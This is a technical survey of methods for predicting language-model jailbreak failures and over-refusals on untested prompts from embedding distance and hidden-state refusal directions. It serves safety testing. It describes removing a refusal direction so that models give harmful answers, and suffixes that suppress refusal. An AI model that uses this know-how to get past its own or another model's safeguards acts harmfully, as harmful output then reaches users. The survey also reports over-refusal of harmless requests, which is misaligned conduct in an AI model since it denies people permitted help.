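# Predicting jailbreak and refusal failures on untested prompts from embedding similarity

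## What is inferred from a tested prompt, and on what assumptions

Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, and testers check the result by sending prompts and labelling the responses. Users will write far more prompts than testers can try, so every safety test involves an inference from tested prompts to untested ones. Testers can base this inference on similarity. Software converts each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors, and testers expect prompts with nearby vectors to fail or succeed alike.

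Suppose a tester asks Llama-3.1-8B, a small, freely downloadable model from Meta, how to spread xenophobic attitudes, and it gives usable advice. The tester has three more prompts: a slight rewording of that question, a question about how to belittle someone because of their gender, and a request for an email that tricks people into giving up their banking details. Most people would guess that the model will also answer the reworded question, will probably answer the one about gender, and might or might not write the email.

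It is unsafe to assume even that a reworded question will get the same result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one plain phrasing of the xenophobia question, and a 28% chance for another phrasing with the same meaning and no trick in it. A tester who began with the riskier phrasing would see a failure within a few tries and would be wrong to expect the same of the other. The pair is extreme, since the riskier phrasing scored highest among 25 rewordings, but probably no one could have picked it out by reading.

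### Refusals, failures and vectors

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. A jailbreak failure occurs when the model gives harmful help that it should refuse, whether or not the prompt contains a trick. In an over-refusal, the model refuses a harmless request, often one that looks dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes XSTest, a test suite for over-refusal with 250 safe prompts.

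Whether an answer counts as a failure depends on which requests count as harmful, and published test sets can include requests that aren't clearly harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activity. Answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine to answer.

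The judge is the person or model that labels a response as a failure or not. Angell and colleagues use a small language model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the job. It scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes matter most where failures are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues write the failure rate that a tester should expect to measure as

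TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p)

where p is the true rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. Take a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. A prompt that truly fails once in 1,000 responses will then seem to fail about 21 times in 1,000, and nearly all of those are the judge's errors.

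A text embedding is a vector that an encoder, a program separate from the model under test, computes from the words of a prompt. A hidden state is a vector computed inside the tested model, which processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a new vector for every token at each of its layers. Each hidden state is therefore identified by a layer and a token position. Angell and colleagues, for example, use the hidden states at the few fixed tokens between the end of the user's question and the start of the response. Embedding distance is how far apart two prompts' embeddings are, measured by the angle between them (cosine distance) or in a straight line (Euclidean distance). Anyone can compute text embeddings for any prompt, but reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

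### Failure as a probability

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and samples one. A setting called temperature controls how often it samples a token other than the most likely one. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and harmful help on another. "This prompt fails" is shorthand for a statement about the prompt's failure probability, which is the chance that one sampled response is a failure when the model and settings are fixed. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats each response as the toss of a biased coin whose bias depends on the model, the prompt and the temperature. Other papers call the same quantity query-risk or, from the attacker's side, the one-shot success probability.

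If prompt i fails with probability p_i and its responses are independent, then N responses contain no failure with probability

(1 − p_i)^N

If a prompt's failure probability is p = 0.02, five responses will all look safe about 90% of the time (0.98^5 ≈ 0.904), so a tester who tries the prompt five times will usually record it as safe. With 150 responses, the chance that all look safe drops to about 5%. Five safe responses are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 45%. These calculations assume that responses are independent, which is an approximation. Broadwater notes that responses from a live service may share server conditions, in which case error bars that assume independence are too narrow.

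Prompts commonly have a small but non-zero probability of producing an unsafe response. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, argue that safety training typically makes unsafe responses rare without removing them. Angell and colleagues found that many questions with a safe first answer produced at least one harmful answer among 10,000.

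A tester who spends 150 responses on 150 different prompts can estimate the average failure probability, but not the probability for any single prompt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the failure probabilities of different prompts as draws from a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. The expected share of prompts with no failures after N responses each is then B(α, β + N) / B(α, β), where B is the Beta function. With illustrative values of α = 0.2 and β = 9.8, the average failure probability is 2%, but a minority of prompts account for most of it. About 57% of prompts would produce no failures in 150 responses, compared with 5% if every prompt had a failure probability of exactly 2%.

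The spread of failure probabilities across prompts also depends on the sampling settings. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled two Llama 2 chat models 49 times per prompt under each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single jailbreak attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but higher temperature lowered the probability for many prompts and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero. A failure probability measured at one temperature therefore can't be assumed to hold for the same prompt at another.

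### How steady refusals are

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. Some of these prompts varied only between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of prompts with more than one label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Stability also differed by topic. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

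For Llama 3.1 8B, one response agreed with the majority label 92.5% of the time. This is the wrong measure for a safety tester because it hides occasional failures. If a prompt fails once in ten responses, its majority label is "refusal", and a single response will match that label 90% of the time without revealing the failures.

Responses often vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest token (greedy decoding). *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that only 12% to 58% of greedy responses were identical from run to run. This happens because the hardware processes requests in batches, and a different batch changes the order in which it adds up numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is chosen, and the text diverges from there. The verdicts changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Some changes in verdict can come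 from the judge. Larsen's judge gave mixed labels for 9 of the 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 7B had produced five identical greedy responses.

Evidence on larger commercial models is thinner. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six, including Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whenever a model refused a benign or controversial prompt, Jordan repeated the prompt in four fresh conversations. This produced 18,072 conversations, covering about 4,500 model-prompt pairs. In at least 399 pairs (9%), the four replies included both a refusal and a non-refusal. This is probably an undercount, because Jordan counted a reply only when two judges agreed on it, and the 399 pairs exclude cases where a model refused a prompt once and then answered it all four times.

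### Estimating a rare failure for one prompt

Direct sampling easily misses rare failures. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 responses will show no failures in a sample of 500 95% of the time. To estimate such low failure rates, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old technique for rare events. It samples from a process in which the event is common, then corrects the estimate for the difference between that process and the original.

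They begin by making an unsafe version of the model. Subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a refusal direction, along which the prompts that the model refuses separate from those it answers. They partly remove this direction from the hidden states while the unsafe version writes. They then sample k responses from the unsafe version, let the judge label them, and compute

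p̂ = (1/k) · Σ_j [ P(x_j | c) / Q(x_j | c) ] · h(x_j)

Here c is the prompt, x_j is the j-th response, P and Q are the probabilities of exactly that response under the original model and the unsafe version, and h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the unsafe version's responses are harmful, compared with one in 10,000 from the original. The weight P/Q of a harmful response then averages about 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate.

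It is hard to choose how unsafe to make the unsafe version. Removing more of the refusal direction yields more harmful samples, but they become less like what the original model would write, and the weights become erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore tune the strength of the change, blend the two models' predictions, and can switch back to the original model after the first tokens.

Estimates from 1,000 such samples generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples in tests on 313 harmful questions and five open models. But 10,000 direct samples cannot confirm a probability far below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison leaves out every question on which direct sampling found no failure. The "1 in 8 million" estimate for the xenophobia question is therefore best read as "very rare". Estimates will usually be too low if the unsafe version seldom writes some kind of harmful answer that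 the original occasionally gives. The method also requires the model's weights, so an outside tester cannot use it on a closed commercial model.

This kind of estimate gives the probability of a behaviour for one fixed prompt whose responses vary. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead vary the prompt. They use greedy decoding, treat each prompt as having one response, and estimate what share of a defined population of prompts triggers a behaviour. For an inference from one prompt to its neighbour, the relevant quantity is the per-prompt probability.

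### Five assumptions

A tester samples responses to prompt x often enough to estimate its failure probability p(x). If an untested prompt y lies at a small embedding distance d(x, y) from x, the tester concludes that p(y) is close to p(x). This conclusion depends on five assumptions.

1. The measured failure rate is stable. Another batch of responses to x, with the same settings and judge, would give about the same number.
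2. The distance tracks what the model responds to. Prompts that the encoder places close together are alike in the respects that decide whether the model refuses.
3. Failure probability changes slowly with distance (local smoothness). In symbols, |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y), where L is the most that the probability can change per unit of distance.
4. No feature outside the distance intervenes. Such a non-local feature would change the model's behaviour in a way that embedding distance does not track.
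5. The model is unchanged between the test on x and the use of y.

If the inequality held with a small L for every pair of prompts, it would settle whether the distance is relevant and whether some other feature intervenes. But a tester can check it only on pairs already sampled. Expecting it to hold for other pairs relies on the assumption that the encoder captures everything important that affects the model's response, and that assumption needs to be tested separately.

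The two phrasings of the xenophobia question show how hard the inequality is to satisfy with a small L. The failure probability is practically zero for one and 0.28 for the other, so if an encoder placed them 0.05 apart (an invented figure), L would have to be at least 5.6. With L at 5.6, the inequality would allow one prompt never to fail and another always to fail once they were about 0.18 apart.

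L may also vary across prompts. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), a study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, reports that small rewordings that kept the meaning flipped the refusal more than 20% of the time for some requests, notably those for texts such as ransomware notes. For requests for executable malware, they never turned a refusal into help. A single L large enough for ransomware notes would therefore give a needlessly loose bound for malware.

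A matching version name is not enough to show that the model is unchanged. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to score the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. The model refused in all 15 runs through the web interface, but the same version never refused through the programming interface (API). GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs on one date and 3 of 20 on another, though with so few runs this difference could be due to chance. Only one of the nine commercial models in Jordan's main experiment was a fixed snapshot, so repeating it would test whatever the providers were then serving for the other eight.

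Kaur argues that running more tests cannot replace these assumptions. Suppose all the harm comes from a region of prompts that the test almost never samples but users almost always draw from. A test that finds no failures then puts no limit on the failure rate in use, however many prompts it contains. Some assumption has to link the tested prompts to untested ones, and smoothness over embedding distance is one candidate.

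### Predicting failures and predicting refusals

The claim that a refusal predicts refusals on nearby prompts rests on the same five assumptions as the claim that a failure predicts failures on nearby prompts, but the claim about refusals needs much stronger evidence.

Suppose L is 2 and y lies 0.05 from x, so their failure probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. If x fails 40% of the time, y fails at least 30% of the time, and the tester has found a second bad prompt without sending it. If instead x has given 150 clean responses, its failure probability is below about 2% at 95% confidence, so the tester can conclude only that y fails less than about 12% of the time. That limit is too high to call y safe if it is a harmful request. To show that y fails less than once in 1,000 responses, the tester would need about 3,000 clean responses to x just to bring x under that limit, and the result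 would then extend to y only if the distance between them were zero. When x fails often, y can fail much less often and still be unsafe, but showing that y is safe requires a bound close to zero.

A single failure is much stronger evidence about a prompt's failure rate than a single refusal. If the prompt fails either 2% or 1% of the time, one failure doubles the odds in favour of the higher rate, while one refusal lowers them by about 1%.

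Clean results add up, and they can be strong evidence about common failures. Kaur compares a clean run of 520 independent trials with a run containing exactly one failure, as evidence on whether a model has a given failure rate or half that rate. The clean run is the stronger evidence when the given rate is above about 0.13%, and the single failure is stronger below that. Above roughly 0.27%, both results favour the lower rate, because even one failure in 520 is fewer than the higher rate predicts. For rare and severe harms, a clean run of this size changes the odds very little.

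If the judge is right, a single harmful response proves that the model can produce it, without any assumption about embedding distance. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an existence proof. It doesn't establish how often the prompt fails. A tester who sends 500 prompts once each and finds one failure may have found a prompt that fails 40% of the time, or one that fails 1% of the time and happened to fail on that draw. Only the 40% prompt supports much of a prediction about its neighbours. Sampling twenty more responses to the same prompt will usually distinguish the two cases, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time will produce no failures in those twenty about 82% of the time, and a prompt that fails 40% of the time almost never will.

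## How distance between prompts is measured

To check local smoothness, a tester has to measure the distance between two prompts. This requires choosing an embedding model, a way to reduce each prompt's token vectors to a single vector, and a distance formula. Each choice can change which prompts count as neighbours.

### From two prompts to one number

The vectors can be text embeddings or hidden states. The distance between two prompts' text embeddings is the same whichever model is under test, so it cannot explain why one model refuses both prompts and another refuses only one. Hidden states can reflect how the tested model treats the two prompts, but outside testers rarely have access to them.

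Encoders and chat models both compute a vector for every token. Mean pooling averages these vectors. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector. In a chat model, each token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so the final vector is the only one computed from the whole prompt. Some encoders, such as the BGE family, add a special token at the start and use its vector.

Hidden states also require a choice of layer. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a detector that follows a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours through the layers and uses changes in their ranking to recognise jailbreaks. At many layers, the wording around a harmful request weakens the request's harmful meaning. The same prompt may be close to harmless prompts at one layer and to harmful ones at another, so a tester who checks only one layer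 would miss the change.

The tester then usually normalises the vectors, dividing each by its length so that all have length one. The two common distance formulas are

cosine distance: d_C(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Euclidean distance: d_E(x, y) = √( Σ_i (x_i − y_i)² )

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x.

Without normalisation, cosine and Euclidean distance can rank prompts differently. Suppose the tested prompt has the vector (1, 0) and two untested prompts have (4, 0) and (1, 1). The prompt at (4, 0) is nearer by cosine distance, at 0 against 0.29, because it points in the same direction as the tested prompt. The prompt at (1, 1) is nearer by Euclidean distance, at 1 against 3. Normalising the vectors to length one turns (4, 0) into (1, 0) and (1, 1) into about (0.71, 0.71). The Euclidean distances become 0 and 0.77, which matches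 the cosine ranking. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that the two rankings always match for vectors of length one, because cosine distance is then half the squared Euclidean distance (d_C = d_E² / 2).

The formulas still give different values for L, the limit on how fast failure probability changes with distance. The two phrasings of the xenophobia question, at an invented distance of 0.05, needed an L of at least 5.6. If 0.05 is their cosine distance, their Euclidean distance is about 0.32 and an L of 0.89 is enough. Halving a small angle halves the Euclidean distance but quarters the cosine distance, so with a fixed L, very close pairs must have much more similar failure probabilities under cosine distance. A value of L can be interpreted only if the tester says which distance it goes with.

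### What text embeddings capture

Developers usually train encoders with contrastive learning, which moves the vectors of paired texts, such as paraphrases, closer together and pushes those of other texts apart. They then check the encoder against human similarity ratings, which mostly reflect topic. Nothing in this process rewards the encoder for separating requests that a chat model answers from those it refuses.

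Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared cosine similarity with human labels for 19 encoders. For the ten whose vectors were well spread, the average rank correlation was 0.86 on STS-B, a standard set of rated sentence pairs. It was 0.59 on question pairs that people had marked as duplicates or not, and 0.24 on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Safety testers need a distance that works on pairs like those in PAWS, because a few words can turn a harmless request into a harmful one.

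**Same topic, opposite intent.** Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, matched each of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest with a similar unsafe one and measured the pairs with 11 encoders. They rescaled each cosine as

(cos − m) / (1 − m)

where m is the encoder's average cosine between random prompts. Unrelated prompts then score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Pairs that differed in figurative language averaged 0.36, so the encoders separated them fairly well. Pairs that differed in context averaged 0.59. One such pair asks how to steal a car and how to steal a car in a video game. Pairs about history averaged 0.64, including one that asks why Hitler attacked Poland and why he was right to. A well-behaved model should answer one prompt in each pair and refuse the other.

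These similarities would matter less if true rewordings always scored higher, but Kim and colleagues did not measure rewordings of the same unsafe prompts.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared how close encoders place a sentence's negation and its paraphrase to the original. For a headline about polar bear DNA helping to fight obesity, eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer than a paraphrase that people had rated as nearly equivalent, and the ninth placed the two equally close. Across the whole dataset, the negation was closer than a roughly equivalent sentence in 52% of cases, and closer than a sentence people had rated as very similar in about 23%. The sentences were general English rather than requests to a chatbot, but an encoder that handles "not" this poorly probably won't separate a request for instructions from a request to leave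 them out.

Translating a prompt keeps the request the same but can move its vector a long way. *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports average cosine similarities between English sentences from a safety benchmark and their translations. The averages were 0.66 for Chinese and 0.35 for Tamil with the encoder embed-v4.0, and 0.76 and 0.74 with arctic-embed-l-v2.0. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) examines vectors taken from language models without further training. In 36% of its comparisons, a sentence was closer to one with a different meaning in the same language than to its own translation.

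Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested how translation affects detection. They scored each new prompt by its highest cosine similarity to any of 13,811 unsafe English prompts. They report AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Translation hurts detection when new attacks resemble known ones. On a benchmark of formulaic attacks, AUC fell from 0.99 in English to between 0.85 and 0.88 after translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic. On Aegis 2.0, a much more varied collection, similarity was already a weak guide in English, with an AUC of only 0.62, and translation barely changed it.

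**A long fictional frame.** Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for a request placed inside a long story, but work on long texts suggests what to expect. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compares the embedding of a whole text with the embeddings of its parts. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on one dataset, the cosine similarity was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. A request that follows pages of story would therefore probably affect the embedding less than the story's opening does, and the prompt could end up closer to other stories than to the request on its own.

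Length may not be the main reason the embeddings of long texts crowd together. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes most of the crowding to changes in content within the text, and a story that leads into a harmful request has such a change. A tester could measure the effect with the method in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024), which inserts irrelevant text at different positions and computes the cosine similarity with the original.

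### Why raw cosines mislead

Two unrelated prompts can have a cosine of 0.9. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), whose cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Real encoders add a similar shared component, which crowds their vectors into a narrow cone. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the average vector of 100,000 sentences in ten languages from one multilingual encoder had a length of 0.84. For vectors of length one, the average cosine between random pairs is about the square of the average vector's length, here 0.71. The average for English alone pointed in almost the same direction, so the shared component comes mostly from the encoder rather than the language.

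A fixed threshold such as "cosine above 0.8" therefore means different things for different encoders. The average cosine between random prompts ranged from 0.09 to 0.72 across the encoders that Kim and colleagues tested. Converting their rescaled figures back gives an average raw cosine between safe and unsafe prompts that differ in context of about 0.90 under ST5-Base and 0.68 under SBERT-all. After rescaling, both are about 0.65. Cosines between the hidden states of chat models need the same correction. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models, and subtracts a separate baseline for each model and layer.

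Subtracting a baseline changes the values but keeps the neighbours in the same order. That order becomes unreliable when most of the variation between vectors lies in a few directions, because those directions then dominate the cosine. Parupudi measured both problems, and the table shows five of the 19 encoders.

| Model | Pooling | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in the largest coordinate |
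|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | mean | 0.996 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | last token | 0.572 | 15% |
| E5-large | mean | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| BGE-base | special first token | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | mean | 0.016 | 0.3% |

E5-large gives unrelated sentences a higher cosine than Qwen2.5-7B does, but its variance is well spread. In the nine models where one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.32 with human labels, against 0.60 in the other ten. Removing the ten dominant directions raised the correlation in those nine to 0.42, while removing ten random directions had little effect. Eight of the nine were plain language models not trained as encoders, so checking for dominant coordinates matters more for hidden states than for text embeddings. However, Parupudi scored general sentence pairs, and a dominant direction that is noise there could still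 carry information about refusals.

How an encoder was trained can also make its cosines arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed this for linear recommendation models, which predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of their vectors. Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. Dividing the second coordinate of every item by 10 and multiplying that of every user by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged, but the item vectors become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine rises to 0.98. One common training objective has the same value for both versions, so the cosine depends on which one training happens to produce. Steck and colleagues expected similar or worse problems in deep networks, but proved the result only for linear models.

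Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine. Training that keeps every vector at length one cannot stretch the coordinates in this way. Bouhsine concedes that normalising afterwards doesn't help, because any stretching has already changed the angles. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) is closer to the view of Steck and colleagues. It argues that cosine depends on the choice of coordinates and that researchers should prefer quantities that don't.

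Bouhsine's defence applies to most modern sentence encoders, whose training uses normalised vectors, but not to the hidden states of a chat model, which is trained to predict the next token. Even for sentence encoders, it shows only that training determines the angles between vectors, and the angle between a sentence and its negation can still be small.

### Closeness to safe examples

A simple way to use distance is to average the vectors of known safe texts and trust new texts close to that average. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this rule on responses rather than prompts, using three public datasets. People labelled the responses in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and a jury of language models labelled those in Aegis 2.0.

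Safe and unsafe responses often differ in topic because they answer different prompts. To remove this difference, Kadadekar kept only BeaverTails prompts with both safe and unsafe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one of each. All responses to a prompt went into the same training, validation or test split. The vectors came from two sentence encoders and the averaged final hidden states of two Qwen2.5 models. The table gives AUC for ranking safe responses above unsafe ones, with ranges across the four sets of vectors.

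| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the safe average | 0.51–0.55 | 0.46–0.50 | 0.36–0.41 |
| Response length alone | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Twelve features of style | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Safe average minus unsafe average | 0.59–0.62 | 0.67–0.74 | 0.75–0.79 |

Closeness to the safe average did little better than guessing on the human-labelled data, and on Aegis it tended to rank unsafe responses above safe ones. The method in the last row scores a response by how far it lies along the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one. Its results show that the same vectors did contain information about safety.

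Unsafe responses can be closer than safe ones to the average safe direction. Suppose the safe responses average (0.6, 0.1) and the unsafe ones (0.8, −0.1). The average cosine with the safe direction is 0.61 for safe responses and 0.77 for unsafe ones, because both groups have a large first coordinate and the unsafe group's is larger. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives (−0.2, 0.2), and safe responses score higher along that direction. Safe examples alone, however many there are, can't reveal this reversal because it depends on where the unsafe examples lie.

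Kadadekar also scored the prompts without the responses. On the full collections, this gave an AUC of 0.68 to 0.73 for BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 for PKU-SafeRLHF, so a score could look good in a test without matched prompts even if it reflected nothing about the responses. With matched prompts, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 for BeaverTails and to exactly 0.50 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The Aegis prompts were not matched, and scoring them alone gave 0.62 to 0.65, which probably explains part of the high Aegis figures in the last row.

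Even the better score would make a poor filter. With one of the sentence encoders and a threshold meant to accept 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted only 17% of the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, while closeness to the safe average accepted 6%. On BeaverTails, both scores accepted about 8% of the safe responses.

The experiment tested distance to an average, not to the nearest tested example, and it did not measure whether any model refuses. The argument about direction still applies to prompts, because a tester who knows that an untested prompt lies close to refused prompts also needs to know how close it lies to answered ones. The refusal direction meets this requirement, since it compares averages for harmful and harmless requests. The comparison group can be small, since 80 to 634 labelled unsafe responses recovered most of the improvement. However, an unlabelled sample with only 5%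 unsafe responses left the score close to guessing.

### Checks before using a distance

A distance between prompts should predict failures better than prompt length does. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to between 10 and 150 words. As the texts grew longer, their average cosine similarity rose from 0.45 to 0.61 under BGE and from 0.90 to 0.97 under averaged DeBERTa vectors. Under all-mpnet-base, it stayed between 0.13 and 0.15. Many jailbreak prompts are much longer than plain requests, so a distance could seem to predict failures when it mostly reflects length.

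To test for this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length and reran Liu's earlier analysis of political forums. The random comments reproduced 81% of the original effect. A safety tester can easily do the same by swapping each prompt's vector for that of a random prompt of similar length and predicting the failures again. If the predictions are nearly as good as before, their accuracy came from prompt length. Subtracting the average vector (centring) is not a safe substitute, because Liu and Shu found that centring followed by normalisation can reverse a genuine effect.

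The stability of refusals differed sharply by topic in Larsen's tests, so a tester could predict a good deal from the topic alone. A useful distance measure should therefore predict failures more accurately than each topic's average failure rate does, and it should separate failures from refusals among prompts on the same topic.

The tester should run these comparisons on held-out prompts, with all rewordings of a request on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test mostly measures how well the distance matches rewordings of the same request. The tester should also choose the layer, the pooling and any threshold before looking at the test results, because the best of thirty layers will look good partly by luck. A second dataset is a harder test. Kadadekar's difference between averages did better than chance in all 24 transfers to another dataset, but its AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.70.

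Finally, the tester should repeat the analysis with other encoders. Alanova and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts and tried three encoders on one benchmark translated into Chinese. BGE-M3 caught 22% of the unsafe prompts and multilingual-e5-large caught 5%. A result that changes this much with the encoder is weak evidence about the prompts. Agreement between encoders can also mislead, because encoders with similar training can fail in the same way. On Aegis 2.0, the three encoders agreed, but none caught more than 7.3% of the unsafe prompts in any language.

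## The internal features that decide whether a model refuses

Two prompts can have nearly identical hidden states and still get opposite responses. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, where the first reflects the prompt's topic and the model refuses whenever the second is above zero. The model refuses a prompt at (10, 0.4) and answers one at (10, −0.4), although their cosine is (100 − 0.16) / (100 + 0.16) ≈ 0.997. It also refuses a prompt at (1, 0.4), whose cosine with the first is only 0.94. Euclidean distance also places the answered prompt closer to the first, at 0.8 versus 9. A tester who used either measure to predict which of the other two prompts the model also refuses would pick the one it answers.

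Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and prompts differ in topic, language, length and style as well as in whatever leads to a refusal. If refusal depends on a small part of this variation, the overall distance between two hidden states will barely reflect it, so researchers have tried to isolate that part.

### Computing a refusal direction

The standard method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model to compute the refusal direction, the same difference between average hidden states that Angell and colleagues use:

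r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They read the hidden states at the fixed tokens just before the response, called template tokens. A prompt x with hidden state h(x) then gets a score, its projection onto the direction:

s(x) = h(x) · r / ‖r‖

In the two-coordinate example, suppose the harmful prompts average (10, 1) and the harmless ones average (10, −1). Then r is (0, 2), and a prompt's score is its second coordinate. The first coordinate, though large, doesn't affect the score because its average is the same in both groups. The tester still has to choose a threshold using prompts with known outcomes.

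Each combination of layer and template token gives a different candidate for r. Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by intervening in the model, using 32 further instructions of each kind. A good candidate had to stop refusals when they removed it and cause refusals when they added it, with little other change in behaviour. To remove a direction, they subtracted each hidden state's projection onto it at every layer and token. This would turn (10, 0.4) into (10, 0). To add it, they added r to the hidden states at one layer.

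They found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tried, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but with the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

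However, removing the direction did not always stop the refusals. On another 159 harmful requests, the altered Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 63% without its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), but to only 4% with it. Llama 2 apparently had another way of refusing. For Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference.

Arditi and colleagues also tested a nonsense suffix that makes Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests, comparing it with random suffixes of the same length on 128 such requests. The model's hidden states stayed strongly aligned with the refusal direction after a random suffix, but their alignment fell to about the level of harmless requests after the effective one. Both kinds of suffix are gibberish, so a text encoder probably couldn't tell which would make the model comply. They tested only one effective suffix on one small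 model, though, and describe their work as an existence proof. They also acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search to cones. A cone contains every combination

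λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Directions sampled from a cone generally controlled refusal, though the weakest became less effective as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction also changed how strongly later layers expressed a perpendicular one, because the layers in between are non-linear. They therefore looked for directions that leave each other's expression unchanged at every layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together produced more harmful answers than removing the difference between averages. Prompt text can also change how strongly the model expresses these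 directions. Suffixes optimised partly to suppress one of them got harmful answers 36% of the time. A prompt can therefore make refusal less likely through a direction that the original score doesn't measure.

Models also refuse for different reasons. A request may be dangerous, or it may require information or a body that the model lacks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, each from at least 32 refused prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular.

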